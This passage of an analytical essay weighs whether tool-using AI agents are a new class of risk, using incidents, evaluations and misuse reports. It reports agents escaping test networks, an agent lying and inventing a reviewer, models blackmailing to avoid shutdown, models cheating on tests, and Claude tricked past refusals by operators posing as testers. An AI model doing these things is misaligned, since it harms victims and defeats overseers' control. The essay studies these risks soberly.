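Khlaaf's argument is also hard to reconcile with the theory of normal accidents, which holds that some accidents happen even under flawless management, although people use both to deny that the attack was new. If basic engineering could have prevented the attack, it was not that kind of accident. Khlaaf's argument is more convincing for the July attack, because an isolated network would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, and AISI later ran a demanding hacking test entirely offline. It is less convincing for agents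 that need live access to do their job, because their owners can't cut the connection.

### Where the precedents stop

People can be at fault for a new kind of failure. GAO blamed the spread of the Morris worm partly on weak passwords and unrepaired flaws, which administrators could have fixed, but the worm was still the first of its kind. The economist Rogoff, in *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine*, takes a similar view of the Hugging Face attack. He blames human error and hubris, but also warns that AI can amplify small errors into catastrophes. Showing that OpenAI was negligent therefore settles who should pay for the attack, but doesn't settle whether the danger is new.

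The clearest difference between agents and older software appears after somebody blocks them.

| | Morris worm | Knight Capital | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the methods | Morris wrote them in advance | An old function repeated one kind of order | Agents found new methods during the attack and shared them |
| Known scale | 1,000 to 6,000 computers | 4 million trades and a loss of over $460 million | 41 production workers, four private code repositories and many credentials |
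| Duration | About two days at most sites | 45 minutes | About two days from the first command |
| Precautions that would have helped | Better passwords and prompt repairs | A second check and an automatic limit | An isolated test network |

The Morris worm could use only the methods programmed into it. Once a site had repaired the two flaws, changed its weak passwords and stopped trusting other machines, the worm could not get in or look for another way. OpenAI made a similar repair to its package server in early July, but agents got back onto the internet within about a day of the tests resuming. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes their escape to a separate, previously unknown flaw.

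Repairing a flaw does less to stop a system that searches for flaws, because it can still find the others. Suppose that a server has five unknown flaws, and that an agent has a 10% chance of finding each one in a night. Its chance of getting out is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. If staff repair one flaw, the chance is still 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%, whereas a worm that can use only the repaired flaw has no chance of getting out. These figures are invented, but the difference between the agent and the worm doesn't depend on them.

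This also limits what Narayanan and Kapoor's approach of governing permissions can achieve. An agent may be able to do more than its permissions formally allow, and a capable agent can widen that gap by itself. Knight's router had far too much freedom to trade, but it could never have given itself access to another company's accounts.

Agents can also deceive people in ways that older software could not. The Morris worm concealed itself by erasing its tracks and imitating ordinary programs, but it could not respond to a new accusation. When a bystander warned that Claude Mythos 5's code was malicious, the agent denied it and invented a second reviewer to vouch for the code. Asking questions is one of the main ways people check a suspicious request, and it works badly if the other side can produce a plausible answer to each one.

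A sceptic can fairly reply that human hackers do all of this. They look for another way in after a company fixes the first, and they lie to anyone who asks. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* makes this point about the Hugging Face attack. It recommends the usual protections, such as least privilege and credentials that expire quickly, and treats the operator's speed and autonomy as new, but not its techniques. It may matter little to a company under attack whether the intruder is a person or a model.

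A company could accidentally start a thousand intruding agents on its own servers, which does not normally happen with human hackers. Fear of prison also deters many human hackers. In 1989, GAO noted that no federal law dealt specifically with computer viruses and that the closest one, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, was untested in such cases. A jury convicted Robert Morris under that law in 1990 for releasing an Internet worm. Prosecuting an agent would not deter other agents, though it might deter their owners.

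### Which meanings of "new" survive

The precedents count most against the claim that agents cause a new kind of harm, because stolen data, lost money and machines that stop working were all familiar before 2026. A permanent loss of human control would be new, but none of the recorded incidents came close to it.

Speed and scale are also weak grounds for calling the risk new. Knight's router traded about 1,500 times a second, while the agents at Hugging Face took most of a day to get from one machine to administrator-level access across several parts of the network. Even by the lowest estimate of its spread, the Morris worm reached more machines than the agents are known to have run code on. Future agents may well do more damage, but the incidents so far fall within the range of what simple programs have already done.

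The claim about the causal route holds in a narrower form. It is new for software to choose harmful methods that nobody wrote into it and to find others when those stop working, though employees and criminals have long done this. Agents combine the adaptability of a human intruder with the ability to run as hundreds of copies, a combination that neither the worm nor a gang of hackers had.

The evidence on safeguards is mixed. Legal responsibility was easy to assign at Knight, and the inquiries into OpenAI suggest that it can be assigned again. Most of the 2026 incidents also depended on the absence of ordinary protections, which shows that companies failed to use them, not that they don't work. The repair of the package server is the best evidence that ordinary protections can fail, because OpenAI applied a standard remedy and agents got past it within days. OpenAI could have disconnected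 the server instead, a stricter remedy that would probably have worked.

An agent would test the safeguards better if it escaped a network that competent engineers had properly isolated, or if it did serious harm despite having minimal permissions and automatic limits running. Either case would be hard to explain as the same kind of failure as Knight Capital's.

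## Why a capability demonstration is not proof of imminent danger

Knight Capital's losses and the break-ins of 2026 were real, but many warnings about agents rest on capability demonstrations, which are tests or staged trials showing that a model can do something dangerous. A model that breaks into a simulated network has not harmed anyone. Whether it soon harms someone depends on several further steps, any of which can fail.

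### From a passed test to real damage

Suppose a security company tests an agent on a copy of the shop, and the agent breaks in and takes the customer list. The shop's real customers would be harmed only if everything in the left-hand column happened.

| Step | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The agent succeeds in the test | It cheated, or it had seen the solution in training |
| It succeeds outside the test | The real shop doesn't have the weakness that the testers planted |
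| It succeeds reliably | It gets in once in fifty attempts, and the failures warn the owner |
| Somebody uses it for this, or it does so unprompted | Thieves have a cheaper method, and agents doing ordinary work have no reason to try |
| The defences fail | The company that hosts the site blocks the strange login |
| Damage follows | The owner changes every password before the thief can use the list |

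Even a recorded success needs checking, because the agent may have cheated. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If an agent copies the answer from the testing software, its success doesn't show that it can break into a shop.

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) criticises researchers for often treating a passed test as direct evidence of risk. A risk assessment normally identifies a hazard, estimates how often it will occur and works out the consequences. A hacking test identifies the hazard but provides only part of the information needed to estimate how often it will occur. That also depends on whether attackers adopt the tool, which they are more likely to do if it saves money, reaches more victims at once, requires little skill or gets past existing defences. The consequences depend on who those attackers are and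 whether the tool lets them do something new.

Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send fraudulent messages to obtain passwords or money. The FBI saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, even though language models write fluent emails cheaply and OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, counted a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web addresses. If the loss of free addresses mattered that much, the difficulty of writing emails was probably not what had been holding criminals back. Some scammers may want clumsy emails, because only the most gullible people reply to them.

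Researchers have misjudged which methods attackers would use before. Since 2013 they have written thousands of papers on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a program misreads them. People who want to fool a camera usually use something simpler, such as a mask, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of criminals using the mathematical methods in those papers to do harm.

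In both examples, a criminal has to choose to use the tool, and the phishing figures could be explained equally well by slow adoption or a lack of interest. Nobody chose to use OpenAI's agents against Hugging Face. OpenAI was already running them, so the attack didn't depend on a criminal finding them worthwhile. The argument about adoption is therefore much stronger for deliberate misuse than for agents that overstep on their own.

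### Thirty-two steps through a network without defenders

In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. The agent has to complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected database, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps fall into nine milestones, including stealing passwords, moving between machines and working out how unfamiliar programs operate.

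Mythos Preview finished 3 of its 10 attempts, and no earlier model had finished any. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. However, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* lists several ways the network was easier to attack than many real ones. It had no defenders or defensive software, and the agent was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The agent also started inside the network, so it didn't have to break in. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

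Three successes out of ten are also a rough measure of reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 60%. How much a failed attempt matters depends on the defences. If nobody is watching, a failure uses only computing time, and an attacker with a 30% chance per attempt has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. But if staff notice the first failure, they may change the passwords and close the route, so the attacker may get only one attempt.

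A newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With so few attempts, luck could explain the increase, but the newer version also completed 3 of 10 attempts on a second network that the earlier one had failed to complete. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones 3 times out of 10. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics cited GPT-5.5's similar scores on hacking tests to argue that Anthropic was exaggerating. The comparison shows that Mythos was less exceptional than it first seemed, but it is hardly reassuring that two companies have such a model instead of one.

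Finding flaws is one skill that has carried over to real software. TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive' for UK cyber security* reports that Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser with the help of Mythos. A similar effort with Opus 4.6 on version 148 found 22. The comparison isn't exact because the versions differ, but that alone can't easily explain a twelvefold difference. But Mozilla was looking for flaws in its own product, and nobody was trying to stop it.

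In December AISI published results from Zero Energy, a harder network with some of the missing defences: encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators, and software that looks for attacks on each machine. AISI had not planted a route through it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute spent five months on the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. That result makes a true success rate below about 74% unlikely, so reliability is no longer much of an obstacle at that level.

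The test still differed from an attack on a real network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that no person or AI system was responding to alarms, that AISI had to turn off one of Windows' protections, and that the network had no cloud services or real users. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* also reports his comment that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The lack of defenders in the test is therefore little reassurance for a business that runs old software and has nobody watching its alarms.

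### Novices in a laboratory

Success on written tests may also fail to carry over to physical work. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, 2025) states that AI systems outperform researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge. This has raised fears that a chatbot could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon.

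*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble producing a virus from genetic material. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. The models of mid-2025, at least, did not turn novices into competent virologists, despite what one might have inferred from written tests.

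The trial is weaker evidence that AI gives no help at all. Four of 77 people succeeded with AI and five of 76 without it, so two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, so the result is consistent with AI nearly doubling the success rate. The AI group also did better on four of the five tasks. In growing cells, for example, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, though this difference could also be due to chance.

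A small gain on each task can be hard to see in a count of people who finish every task. Suppose a sequence has three independent tasks and AI help raises a novice's chance of completing each from 40% to 50%. The chance of completing all three rises from 6.4% to 12.5%, a difference that a trial with about 76 people in each group would usually miss. This may partly explain why the British government, summarising AISI's work, could report that models help non-experts succeed at laboratory work that had been out of their reach. Helping with a procedure is easier than getting a beginner through the whole sequence.

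### Blackmail in a staged office

In tests of propensity, researchers choose the situation as well as the task. In 2025 Anthropic gave models control of an email account at a fictional company. Each model read that an executive was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) recalls that Claude blackmailed the executive to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 did this in 96% of runs of one version, and that models from several other companies often did it too.

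The researchers built the scenario to force a choice. They put the secret right beside the threat and left the model no obvious harmless way to reach its goal. They acknowledged this, and said they knew of no such behaviour in real use. The test was a reasonable way to find out whether a model would ever resort to blackmail, but the 96% rate doesn't show how often agents will blackmail people, just as a crash test doesn't show how often drivers hit walls. If one email job in a million gave an agent a secret, a threat and no alternative, a 96% rate in that situation would mean about one blackmail attempt per million jobs.

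*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers don't share, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers reported remarkable conversations with the apes, but when the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied videos of a chimpanzee named Nim, he found that Nim was often copying signs his teachers had just made. The paper argues that scheming research has similar faults, such as reliance on striking anecdotes, missing control conditions, and the use of words like "wants" for behaviour that may have a simpler explanation.

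Control conditions for the blackmail test would change one thing at a time. If the model also threatened the executive when nobody planned to shut it down, the threat of shutdown could not be the explanation. Lynch and colleagues ran some variations like this, changing the model's goal or removing the threat of replacement, so criticism about missing controls applies less to their experiment than to a single alarming transcript.

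A model might also blackmail somebody because it recognises the plot of a story and continues it. Claude blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This counts against the story explanation. But Anthropic later found that what Claude writes about its surroundings is a poor guide to why it acts, so the comparison can't rule that explanation out.

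### How much a pass should change an estimate

Luca Righetti argued in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024) that an AI system can pass many tests of dangerous knowledge without being dangerous. An easy biology test is more useful for ruling out danger than for establishing it, because a model that fails probably can't help anyone make a weapon, while a model that passes may only know what is in textbooks.

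Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, shows why. Suppose that, before testing, a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous in some specified way. A dangerous model would pass the test 90% of the time, and a harmless one 40% of the time. After a pass, the probability is

P(dangerous | pass) = (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95) ≈ 10.6%

and after a fail it is

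P(dangerous | fail) = (0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.95) ≈ 0.9%

In the same example with 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous, and 45 of those pass the test. Of the 950 harmless models, 380 also pass. So only 45 of the 425 models that pass are dangerous. A pass therefore raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 5% to about 11%, while a fail lowers it to about 0.9%.

If dangerous models pass a harder test 60% of the time and harmless ones only 5%, a pass raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 5% to about 39%. A fail lowers it only to about 2.2%, because more of the dangerous models fail than on an easier test. A company that wants to rule out danger may therefore need a different test from a government that wants to confirm it.

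The starting estimate matters just as much. If other evidence had already put the chance of danger at 40%, a pass on the easy test would raise it to 60%. People who agree about the test may still disagree about a demonstration because they started from different estimates, for instance if one of them gives more weight to the Hugging Face attack.

Righetti's point also depends on dangerous models rarely failing the easy test. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of noticing when it was being tested. Noticing a test isn't the same as failing it on purpose. But if some dangerous models did fail deliberately, so that only 60% of them passed, a fail would look the same as before but leave a 3.4% chance of danger instead of 0.9%.

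### Possible, likely and soon

All these percentages are about whether a model is dangerous, not when it might cause harm. It is easy to confuse the claims that an event is possible, likely or imminent. A good demonstration can show that an event is possible, meaning that there is some way it could happen. Judging whether it is likely also requires knowing how often people or agents will try and how often the defences will hold. Calling it imminent requires a reason to expect it within a short period.

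An event can be almost certain in the long run and still be unlikely soon. For example, a country with a 5% chance each year of suffering a certain kind of attack has a 92% chance of at least one within 50 years. In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said it was "likely, if not inevitable" that AI agents would breach the country's cyber defences, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. Such a warning, with no deadline or indication of how serious the breach would be, is hard to prove wrong and gives little idea of how much to spend on defences this year.

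Haigh's wording after the Zero Energy test was more exact. He considered it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest existing models could compromise some share of UK company networks by themselves, given the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees. He was still describing what the models could do, and didn't say that anyone was about to use them that way.

### Amodei's forecast about swarms

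Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put a timeframe on his warning in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026 that called on AI companies to slow down. He worries, as quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a large group of hijacked computers under one controller). He adds that the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars and would keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

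The period Amodei names runs from 12 March to 12 September 2027. He worries that a swarm of AI agents will be able to take over the internet by then, but he gives no probability. Some coverage made this sound firmer. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, shortened the period to "within half a year", and the headline in Tom's Guide had swarms possibly "completely taking over the internet" in 6 to 12 months, which turns a claim about ability into one about an event. If no botnet has appeared by the end of the period, Amodei's forecast could still have been right, because a swarm might have had the ability and not used it. That makes the forecast hard to check, since nobody can safely test whether agents can take over the internet.

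Amodei gives two main grounds. The first is the Hugging Face attack. He thinks more capable agents with a similar level of misalignment could have caused a catastrophe, and notes that milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The second is that progress in AI capability is accelerating.

The first ground is well documented, but it supports only the claim that such a swarm might misbehave. The claim about scale depends on the second. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and models released since then have beaten that trend. At that rate, agents could handle tasks about 2.4 times as long after six months and almost six times as long after a year. The agents in July are known to have run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers. A takeover of the internet would involve many millions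 of machines, and a trend in task length doesn't show how agents would reach that many.

How far an attack spreads depends more on how many machines have the same flaw than on how long a task the attacker can carry out. The Morris worm spread widely without any ability to plan. Agents that found an unknown flaw in software used everywhere might spread very quickly even if they were no better at long tasks than they are now. Without such a flaw, they would have to attack one network after another, and the ability to do longer tasks would help them much less than the flaw would have. Mozilla's results make it more plausible that models can find such flaws, and that software companies can use the same models to find them first.

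The botnet would also have to persist. In early 2026 METR judged that agents could not keep a rogue deployment running inside one company against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected this to change within months, so its judgment doesn't refute Amodei. But on the open internet, thousands of companies and governments would be trying to remove the botnet, while the agents would depend on computing power that somebody else pays for.

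Computer Weekly's *Ciaran Martin* (2025) gives another reason for doubting the scale of the damage. Martin, who founded the NCSC, recalls past hype about coming catastrophes. He argues that cyberspace has so far seen harm without catastrophe because systems that protect lives tend to have fail-safes, the most dangerous capabilities have stayed with states that worry about escalation, and code useful for attack is usually useful for defence too. He thinks AI puts the last two reasons in question. An agent that is only trying to pass a test has no reason to avoid escalation, so past experience is a weaker reason to dismiss Amodei's scenario.

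The Siasat Daily, an Indian newspaper, called the prediction "a forecast from a man selling the product". Amodei has an interest in people thinking of AI as powerful. He also asked his own industry to slow down, which could cost Anthropic money, or could help it if rivals slowed down more. His possible motives are weak evidence about whether the prediction is right. Support from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is weak evidence too. He agreed with the need to "pace the frontier" but did not endorse the dates in the reply that Tom's Guide quotes.

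The forecast describes a possible danger, and July's events make part of it credible. But it doesn't establish that a takeover of the internet is likely, and "6–12 months" is Amodei's judgment about a fast-moving technology, not a calculation. A simulation of many separate networks, with different software and people defending them, could provide stronger evidence. The forecast would look much more realistic if a group of agents spread through most of those networks and stayed there after the defenders knew about them.

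### What tests miss

Demonstrations can also make AI look safer than it is. AISI's measurements of hacking ability limit each task to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The limit makes models easier to compare over time, but it holds back the newest ones. Without it, they succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a time horizon. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. An attacker with more money, a better harness or a person to steer the agent might do better than any published result.

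Experts underestimated the models in the case of Zero Energy. AISI had built the network, knew its defences and had tested models for years, but its prediction proved wrong before the end of the year. It now describes its results as a minimum. One wrong prediction doesn't show that experts usually err in this direction, and the setup error that made the attack easier may have contributed. But after this mistake, it is risky to assume that the remaining defences, such as people responding to alarms, will hold for long just because no test has yet shown them failing.

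Some behaviour that researchers had seen only in staged settings has since occurred outside them. In December 2025, Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported that AISI had found no harmful spontaneous behaviour in any model it tested, and had seen early signs of abilities linked to autonomy only in tightly controlled experiments. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face, and a Claude agent was deceiving the developers of a public software project. After these incidents, people could no longer dismiss the staged tests of 2025 on the grounds that "this only happens in the lab".

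In the blackmail test, however, Claude blackmailed the fictional executive to save itself, whereas the agents of 2026 were mostly trying to finish a task. In July some of them gave up their own runs to help the group. As in the staged tests, the agents knowingly broke rules and deceived people in pursuit of a goal, but so far there is much less evidence that models do this to survive. A fair assessment of how well demonstrations predict real events should also include those with no known sequel, such as the adversarial examples, and not just the ones that came true.

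### What waiting costs

If people wait for proof that a danger is imminent, they may not get it until the damage is done. After the incidents in AI tests, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said that detecting such behaviour after the fact would not be enough.

More expensive precautions need stronger evidence. Suppose the shop has a 2% chance this year of an attack that would cost $50,000, and a $300 backup system would prevent most of the loss. The expected loss is $1,000, so the backup is worth buying even though the attack probably won't happen. Closing the website would also prevent the attack, but the owner would lose far more than $1,000 in sales. A demonstration that raised the estimated chance of an attack from 1% to 2% could justify buying the backup and still fall far short of justifying closing the website.

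Amodei accepts a standard of this kind. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he criticised people who "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them". His September plan begins with a fairly easy measure, giving outside evaluators the same access to a company as its employees. The more demanding part is a slowdown. He believes that gaining even "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time to make AI safer (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down*, 2026). Delay would also postpone whatever good the models might do, including for defenders such as Mozilla. The case for embedded evaluators holds even if swarms arrive much later than he forecasts, but justifying a slowdown of a year or two would take much better evidence that the danger is close.

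Defenders have limited time to act after a demonstration. AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, trailed the leading closed models by 4 to 7 months in hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 months in its 2025 evaluations. Haigh expects open models with abilities like Astra's during 2027. If a hospital needs a year to replace its oldest systems and starts only after a demonstration that a leading model can break into them, an open model will be able to do the same 5 to 8 months before the hospital finishes.

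## What attackers have done with tool-using agents

In September 2025, Anthropic found a group using Claude to break into real organisations, seven months before any model completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network. Attacks like this differ from the accidents in AI companies' tests because someone intended the harm, so the important question is how much the agents helped.

### Spies who kept the approvals

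Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of break-ins. The attackers took account details and internal data, and apparently passed their access on to other teams.

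The operators built a harness around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The harness split each attack into small tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, such as finding weaknesses, breaking in and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and gave approval before Claude broke in, used stolen passwords to go further, or took data out. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

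The 80% to 90% figure measures the amount of work, not who made the important decisions. The operator could have ended that attack by refusing approval, just as the shop owner can refuse a command, so someone intended the harm. The agents changed how many break-ins one person could supervise at once.

Claude is trained to refuse such work. The operators told it that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. They also gave it tasks that each looked legitimate, which exploited the weakness Mitchell and colleagues had seen in safeguards that check each action separately.

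Claude did a large share of the work, but some of it was worthless because Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. For example, it reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery. The attackers had to check its claims, which slowed them down. Anthropic considers this need for checking an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The estimate warrants caution. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that other security teams could have used to check its account. It inferred Claude's independence from the pace and volume of requests, which reached several operations per second. That pace is strong evidence that nobody was typing the commands, but it doesn't show that Claude did 80% or 90% of the work. The company could also see only what happened on Claude,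 so if the operators did other work elsewhere, their share was larger than Anthropic estimated.

### The breach in Mexico

More evidence is available for a series of break-ins at Mexican government agencies, because the attacker left conversations with Claude where outsiders could find them. Gambit Security, an Israeli company, discovered the conversations, and Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports its findings. The attacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including tax, voter and civil records. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* counts nine agencies breached between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, and attributes the attack to a small group instead of one person.

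The attacker chose the first targets and asked Claude where else to find government employees' identities. Claude ran thousands of commands on the agencies' networks. It had first objected when the attacker claimed to be looking for security flaws for a reward but also wanted the logs deleted, saying that legitimate testers don't need to hide what they do. The attacker then stopped arguing and gave Claude detailed instructions, which got it to comply, although it still refused some later requests.

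OpenAI says its models refused the attacker's attempts to break its rules, but Gambit says ChatGPT gave advice on moving through the networks. *AI in the Breach*, an analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, also found that OpenAI's models had processed the collected data. The models therefore seem to have complied with at least some of the attacker's requests.

The extent of the breach is disputed. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached its systems. Gambit published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding, so it had an interest in publicity. Its figure of 195 million taxpayer records also exceeds Mexico's population of roughly 130 million, so the records can't each belong to a different living resident. However, Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts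 involved. It is unclear what the attacker did with the data. These reports also don't count failed attempts, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate.

Dragos helped Gambit investigate one victim, the water utility that serves Monterrey. Dragos examined more than 350 files, mostly attack scripts written by AI. Claude found a server linked to the utility's industrial equipment and identified it as important, although the attacker had shown no interest in such systems. Claude then tried to guess the password and failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the equipment that controls the water.

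This part of the Mexican case comes closest to supporting the argument for a new class of risk, because the agent picked out a dangerous target that its user had apparently not thought of. But the user wanted to do harm and had asked the agent to explore the network, and a human accomplice might have suggested the same target.

Dragos found no new techniques. It thinks Claude mainly made the attackers faster, by writing and improving tools in hours rather than the usual days or weeks. Dragos says it has not seen attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure, despite public fears. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a more modest role for the models, saying they helped the attackers troubleshoot problems.

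### Fifty targets and two students

By 2026 the method had spread beyond one state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including by several groups that ran agents against many organisations at once.

| Attackers | Targets | Known results | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking espionage group | About 50 organisations | Student data from an education company, access to a retailer's live systems, and citizens' records from a government agency | Built the automated workflows, used their results and took part in some break-ins |
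| One French-speaking hacktivist | 42 organisations, including political parties, media and their software suppliers | Access to at least 14, and 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases | Directed the agents and published private data about political opponents |
| Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Companies with exposed passwords or other weaknesses | More than a terabyte from one company, and data on about 200 customers of another | Set general goals and demanded ransoms |
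| GTG-20006, a group linked to Russian espionage | More than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and Europe | Email from at least eight organisations, and over 300,000 national identity records | Made each targeting decision and adjusted the workflows |

GTG-10007, a group that included two undergraduates, had agents that divided work among other agents, saved what they learned between sessions and kept running while the group's members were away. One workflow identified more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in a month. In its own laboratory, the group also confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product.

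The three break-ins that Anthropic describes amount to 6% of GTG-10007's targets, compared with at least 33% for the hacktivist. The hacktivist was not necessarily more skilled. A group that scans fifty organisations and pursues the easiest will have a lower success rate than somebody who works on each target for days, and Anthropic may not have described every success. An attacker with a low success rate can also do a lot of damage if each attempt takes little effort or money, since a 6% rate across 5,000 targets would yield 300 break-ins.

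Anthropic published technical traces from several of these campaigns, so those are easier to check than GTG-1002. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, writes that security experts have largely applauded the report, but that it gives no broader figures on the scale of misuse. Anthropic selected the most notable cases and says they are not typical, so they show that agents have helped people do real harm but not how often this happens.

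### New attacks or cheaper ones

The methods in all these campaigns were old. Anthropic describes the attacks as "familiar", involving stolen passwords, unpatched software and phishing, but says their economics have changed. Agents now do work that used to require a team. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike wrote that attackers in 2025 used AI to "accelerate and optimize their existing techniques", according to Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*.

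Lower costs can still put new victims at risk. An attack pays if

*p* × *V* > *c*

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* what the attacker would gain and *c* the cost of trying. Suppose that a thief has a 5% chance of extorting $20,000 from the online shop, an expected gain of $1,000. If an attempt takes $3,000 worth of skilled work, the shop is safe because it isn't worth attacking. If an agent cuts the cost to $300, the attack pays, even though the thief is no more likely to succeed and the shop's defences are the same as before.

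It is less certain how far agents replace skill. Anthropic writes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* disagrees, based on its own review of how attackers use AI. It finds that unskilled people produce tools that technically work but that they can't improve, while skilled people get far more out of the same models. The September cases fit both views to some extent. One of the students was hardly a novice, since he had worked at a security company and was applying for a hacking job. But the attacker in Mexico showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems and relied on Claude for it.

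In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Guru, Moix and Klein of Anthropic looked more systematically for new kinds of attack. They analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They sorted 13,873 actions using ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques, and every action fitted an existing category. This is evidence against a new kind of attack, but a method that sorts actions into existing categories is likely to find that they fit.

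Guru and colleagues consider the most important change to be an agent that links the steps by itself and decides what to do next, but the catalogue has no category for this. They gave GTG-1002 their highest possible risk score, although it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers. It differed from them in its harness. This supports the view that tools can matter more than a model's knowledge, but it is an argument about how attackers organise their work, since people still chose the targets.

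The best evidence that tool-using agents pose a new class of risk comes from the group GTG-20006. Security software often recognises malware by features of earlier copies, so attackers have to rebuild their tools after each detection. This group's agents tested its malware against security products and rewrote it until it went undetected. The Morris worm had no way to respond once defenders recognised it. Human programmers have always been able to rewrite detected malware, but this took them time, and defenders relied on that delay.

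The most autonomous attacks were not always the most damaging. Anthropic says that people directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins it reports. A company that wants to limit its losses therefore can't focus only on the most autonomous attackers.

### What the totals show

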